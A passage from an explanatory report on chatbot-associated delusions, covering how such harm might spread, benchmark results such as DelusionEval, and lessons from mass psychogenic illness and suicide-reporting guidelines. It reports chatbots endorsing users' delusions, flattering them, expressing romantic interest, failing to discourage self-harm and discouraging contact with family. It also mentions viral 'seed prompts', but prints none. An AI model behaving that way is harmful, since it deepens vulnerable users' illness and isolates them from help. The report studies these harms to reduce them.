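| Comparison conditions | Nothing published | Vanderbilt and Danish records | No |
| Overlap between lists | Nothing published | News lists; clinic lists with patients' consent | No |
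| Copied text | AI agents on Moltbook | Logs that users have donated | To follow a seed across many users |

The Reddit analysis would be the quickest to extend because the posts are public. The hospital comparisons would provide better evidence about illness, and the records for them already exist. Donated logs could show that a seed prompt came before someone's delusion, but 19 people are far too few to estimate how often that happens.

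Company logs could provide a much stronger test than any of these. Software companies often give an update to a random sample of users before releasing it to everyone. If the update causes harm, signs of delusion should increase in that sample from the start and stay level among other users. If the harm also spreads between people, these signs should increase later among users who still have the old model but know someone with the new one, or have pasted text from them. If the only change is in how readily people recognise and report delusions, reports should increase equally in both groups, and the conversations themselves should show no difference.

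It would be unethical for the company to deliberately give people a model it suspects of feeding delusions, but it could ethically analyse an update it has already released. The company would have to apply the same definition of delusion to every conversation, without knowing which model had produced it, and keep users' identities from the researchers. It would also need to know who had been in contact with whom, which it could learn from chat logs only when a user mentions a friend or pastes a traceable text.

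## Limiting spread without hiding harm

The choice of countermeasures depends on how much of the harm linked to chatbots passes from person to person, which nobody yet knows. Companies can reduce the number of people whom chatbots harm directly, while moderators, doctors and journalists can reduce the number of further cases each case leads to. The table uses the earlier formula for a chain of cases to show the eventual total from 100 first cases if contagion is weak (a reproduction number of 0.3) or strong (0.9).

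| | Weak contagion | Strong contagion |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 143 | 1,000 |
| Half as many first cases | 71 | 500 |
| Half as much spread from each case | 118 | 182 |

Halving the number of first cases always halves the total. Halving the spread prevents 82 per cent of cases when contagion is strong but only 18 per cent when it is weak. The closest thing to a real estimate, from a study of ordinary mental disorders in Finnish school classes, was about 0.08 new cases per existing case. Contagion that weak is a reason to start with the chatbots, although seed prompts might spread more easily than depression.

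### Chatbots that feed delusions less often

OpenAI has withdrawn the sycophantic update of April 2025 and has also removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models behave better, with 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, mostly while using GPT-4o. Each model received an excerpt ending with one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest in the user.

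GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50 per cent of its new replies, compared with 16 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 and 64 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 25 per cent for the chatbots in the original conversations. Newer models were not always better, and every model showed some of the harmful behaviours. The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour 86 per cent of the time, but that is not a fair baseline because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which a chatbot behaved badly.

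Chatbots still did worse in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to excerpts of about 20 messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30 to 41 per cent. Companies that test only short exchanges will miss some of the risk. The test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the user, because each conversation continued with the original chatbot's reply rather than the new one.

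Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which Elaine Shen and colleagues typed 79 statements suggesting psychosis and 79 similar neutral ones into three versions of ChatGPT. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones in the free version, and about nine times as high in GPT-5 Auto, a paid version. Some gap was inevitable because neutral statements are easy to answer well. The difference between versions is more worrying, because most people use the free one. In the scripted conversations of *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, even GPT-5 flattered users and rarely pushed back.

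Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, want companies to test models for these risks before release and to prompt very heavy users to take a break or sleep. Sleep loss is a plausible target because Ms. A had lost sleep before both of her episodes, but the paper reports no trial results for sleep prompts.

The increase in suicidal language after restrictions on companion chatbots suggests that abrupt changes can also do harm. A company that makes a chatbot less affectionate should therefore tell users in advance and help them find human support.

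### Removing seed prompts

Deleting a seed prompt stops readers from copying it but does not affect characters that a model produces unprompted. Speed matters because, by the rough estimate based on Lopez's figures, about seven readers have to paste each user's seed to produce one new poster. If a moderator removes the seed after three readers have pasted it, the removal more than halves its spread, provided nobody has reposted it.

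Some forums already have suitable rules. For example, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of AI consciousness and limits chatbot-written text. The effect of such rules on overall spread is hard to judge from one group, because people can post the same material elsewhere. A platform could measure that effect by introducing a rule in some groups before others and counting copies of the same text across the whole site.

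Bans also have drawbacks. Someone whose posts disappear may conclude that the moderators are suppressing the truth, and move to a private group with fewer sceptics. People can also come to doubt their own chatbot's revelations when they see that other users received similar ones, and deleting every such post would hide the similarities. Moderators could instead remove working seed prompts but allow short excerpts from chatbots' replies, with an explanation of why they sound alike.

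### Separation and a credible explanation

Doctors have long experience of ending outbreaks of mass psychogenic illness. Timothy Jones, who investigated the McMinnville outbreak, described the usual approach in *Mass Psychogenic Illness: Role of the Individual Physician* (2000). Doctors separate the people who are ill, examine them promptly and run enough basic tests to rule out a serious illness. They keep patients away from emergency crews and reporters where possible, and share test results quickly. They also tell patients that their symptoms are real, that anxiety may be contributing and that others are recovering.

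Further testing can backfire. Patients may take it as a sign that the doctors suspect a poison, and anyone who has enough tests will get an abnormal result. But doctors can find it hard to stop. *Mass Psychogenic Illness: Demography and Symptom Profile of an Episode* describes an outbreak that 83 per cent of guardians blamed on poisoned cake. The doctors thought the illness was clearly psychogenic but investigated anyway because the parents were so anxious.

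Telling people what is wrong is the hardest part. *Chronic mass psychogenic illness among women in Derashe Woreda*, a study from southern Ethiopia, recommends explaining early and firmly that the cause is psychological. In *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness* (2000), Simon Wessely agreed that a firm public message would probably limit spread. But he warned that it might alienate people already ill, because most of the public take "psychogenic" to mean imaginary. Patients who feel disbelieved can prove their suffering only by staying ill. When 34 workers on a New York bridge developed similar symptoms, their employer resisted the diagnosis because it did not want to "make light of what happened to them".

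Saying nothing has its own risks. In *Mass Psychogenic Illness in Haraza Elementary School, Erop District, Tigray, Northern Ethiopia*, one person reported turning to a traditional religious service because no health institution had adequately explained the illness. Wessely noted that there was little evidence for any way of managing these outbreaks. Patients often recover quickly after doctors separate them, but acute anxiety tends to pass quickly anyway.

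Doctors can't use this approach unchanged for AI-associated delusions. In McMinnville, investigators had found no poison and could honestly say so. A psychiatrist would have to read a patient's conversations with a chatbot before ruling out that it played a part in the illness, and might find that it did. A person with a delusion may also deny being ill.

A more credible explanation would acknowledge that the chatbot really did write the messages the patient saw, and add that it writes similar ones to many other people. This takes the experience seriously while disputing what the patient concludes from it. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that clinicians go through parts of the chat with the patient, agree on limits to chatbot use, restore sleep, reduce drug use and involve the family. Someone who is psychotic may also need medication, as Ms. A did.

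Separation would mean a break from the chatbot and from people who share the delusion, but not from everyone else. It might work better as prevention than as treatment, because the German tic patients who changed their social media use recovered no better than those who did not. A support group of people who have come to doubt their chatbots brings affected people together instead of separating them, but for someone with a delusion, that may be more useful than being alone.

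### Vienna's subway

The best-known attempt to prevent imitative suicides by changing news coverage took place in Vienna, where subway suicides rose sharply between 1984 and mid-1987. A working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines and persuaded the press to stop reporting individual cases. According to *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994), subway suicides fell by 75 per cent in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years.

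Unusually high numbers tend to fall anyway, but chance is unlikely to have kept them low for so long. A more serious problem is that some people may have died in other ways instead, so the total number of suicides matters more. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* pooled three studies of suicides after the release of guidelines, one from Austria and two from Canada. The combined estimate was a 3 per cent fall, with a 95 per cent interval from a 16 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise.

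The fall was largest in the Austrian study, and clearest in regions where the media had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. That pattern is good evidence for an effect in Austria, because a national trend would have affected every region. The Canadian guidelines may have achieved less because some journalists opposed them. Guidelines evidently need newspapers' cooperation to work, and even then only Austria provides much evidence that they save lives.

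### Stories about people who survive

Vienna's newspapers mostly stopped reporting the deaths, so their experience provides little evidence about whether some stories could help. Researchers call this kind of protective influence the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of other ways to cope.

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, studied 497 articles that Austria's 11 largest newspapers published in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared suicides in the week from publication with those in a week shortly before, in the areas where it reached more than 10 per cent of people. The weekly rate rose by an average of 0.04 per 100,000 people across all the articles, but fell by 0.08 after articles about people who had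 coped with a crisis without attempting suicide. In one such article, the singer Tom Jones recalled considering suicide before his first hit.

This is weak evidence for an effect. Fewer than one article in ten was of this kind, and the difference explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in suicide rates. The researchers tested dozens of features, some of which would seem to matter by chance. Articles from the same area and week also shared the same suicide figures, so the 497 articles were not independent tests.

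Such correlations can easily mislead. Suicides tended to rise after articles that gave contact details for a support service, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other features. They suspect that articles quoting experts and promoting prevention often contained sensational material too. The correlation therefore doesn't show that printing a helpline number causes suicides.

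Stories about people who recovered from AI-associated delusions might help in a similar way, by showing readers how to recover as well as warning them. The Austrian study did not test this, since it measured only suicides.

### Guidelines and chatbot stories

Media guidelines change what journalists write about suicide. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* found that after guidelines were released, articles were 33 per cent more likely to leave out the method, 16 per cent more likely to avoid reducing a suicide to one cause, and 56 per cent more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention. The evidence for most other recommendations was too imprecise to show a change.

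Much of the advice in *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide*, published by the British helpline charity Samaritans in June 2026, applies to chatbots, although the guidelines do not mention them. The guidelines ask journalists to leave out methods and suicide notes, avoid speculating about a single trigger and tell readers where to find help. They also advise against calling several deaths an "epidemic", because the deaths may be a coincidence and talk of clusters can lead to more suicides. Even stories of recovery can be risky if they describe a method.

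Detailed guidelines for chatbot cases do not appear to exist yet. The closest equivalents include a September 2025 session for reporters, *AI chatbots and mental health: How to report responsibly on a new risk*. After OpenAI published its figures on suicide risk among ChatGPT users, the Public Health Communications Collaborative suggested that health communicators share warning signs and details of free or low-cost mental health services. Only 18 of the 71 articles that Hudon and two colleagues reviewed included a helpline or other crisis resource.

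Applying the existing guidelines to chatbots creates a problem that Vienna's newspapers did not have. A chat log can contain a person's last words and details of how they died, which Samaritans wants journalists to leave out. It can also be the best evidence that a product encouraged someone to die. If newspapers withheld every log as they would a suicide note, the public would learn much less about what chatbots do.

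Journalists can avoid most of this conflict by choosing which details to print. A reporter can describe how a chatbot discouraged someone from talking to their family, and name the model and the dates, without printing the method or the farewell. A story can also follow the advice against naming a single cause and still report what the chatbot wrote, alongside the person's earlier illness, drug use or lost sleep.

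### What silence would cost

A story about harm linked to a chatbot can help readers recognise what is happening to a friend, whereas another report of a death on the subway told Viennese readers little they could use. 404 Media describes a man named David who could not describe his friend's beliefs until he heard others use the phrase "AI psychosis". The phrase may have been imprecise, but it gave him a reason to think that the chatbot was involved. Blum's *AI psychosis* describes a Mashable story that listed warning signs and ways to get help, which makes coverage more useful to families.

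Coverage also pressures companies. Many of the articles in Hudon's review reported that a company had announced safety updates, though lawsuits and the companies' own findings could also have prompted those updates. *Reporting on Suicide*, RTDNA's guidance for broadcast journalists, makes the general point that less coverage is not automatically safer, because communities can't address a problem they don't know about.

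Journalists have a strong reason for restraint when reporting on suicides but a much weaker one when reporting on delusions, which news stories are unlikely to spread. The main exception is a working seed prompt, which a curious reader could easily paste into a chatbot. A journalist can explain what the prompt does without printing all of it.

### A reporting system that raises its own count

Journalists and support groups have become the main collectors of these accounts, partly because there is no established system for reporting harm from chatbots. In Open Forum, Hudon calls for systematic monitoring like that for medicines. Olisaeloka and colleagues also want adverse-event reporting (reports of suspected harm from doctors, users or companies after a product's release). They want companies to update their products in response.

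Such a system would increase the number of known cases as soon as it opened. Raising the share of cases that officials learn about from 5 to 20 per cent would quadruple the annual count, even if no more people were falling ill. Newspapers might then write about a surge in cases, which would prompt more reports and raise the next year's count as well.

The reporting system is still worth having, because without it a fault in a new model could harm many people before anyone noticed. But its operators should announce beforehand that the number of reports will rise. Each report should record when the harm began, which model the person used, any earlier illness and what led to the report. It should also record whether the person got the belief or a chatbot prompt from someone else, which the Human Line Project's form for relatives and friends did not ask.

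A fixed group of clinics could ask every new patient with psychosis the same questions about chatbots, starting at least a year before the system opens. If the share of these patients with chatbot-linked delusions stays level while the national count rises, most of the increase is probably due to better reporting.
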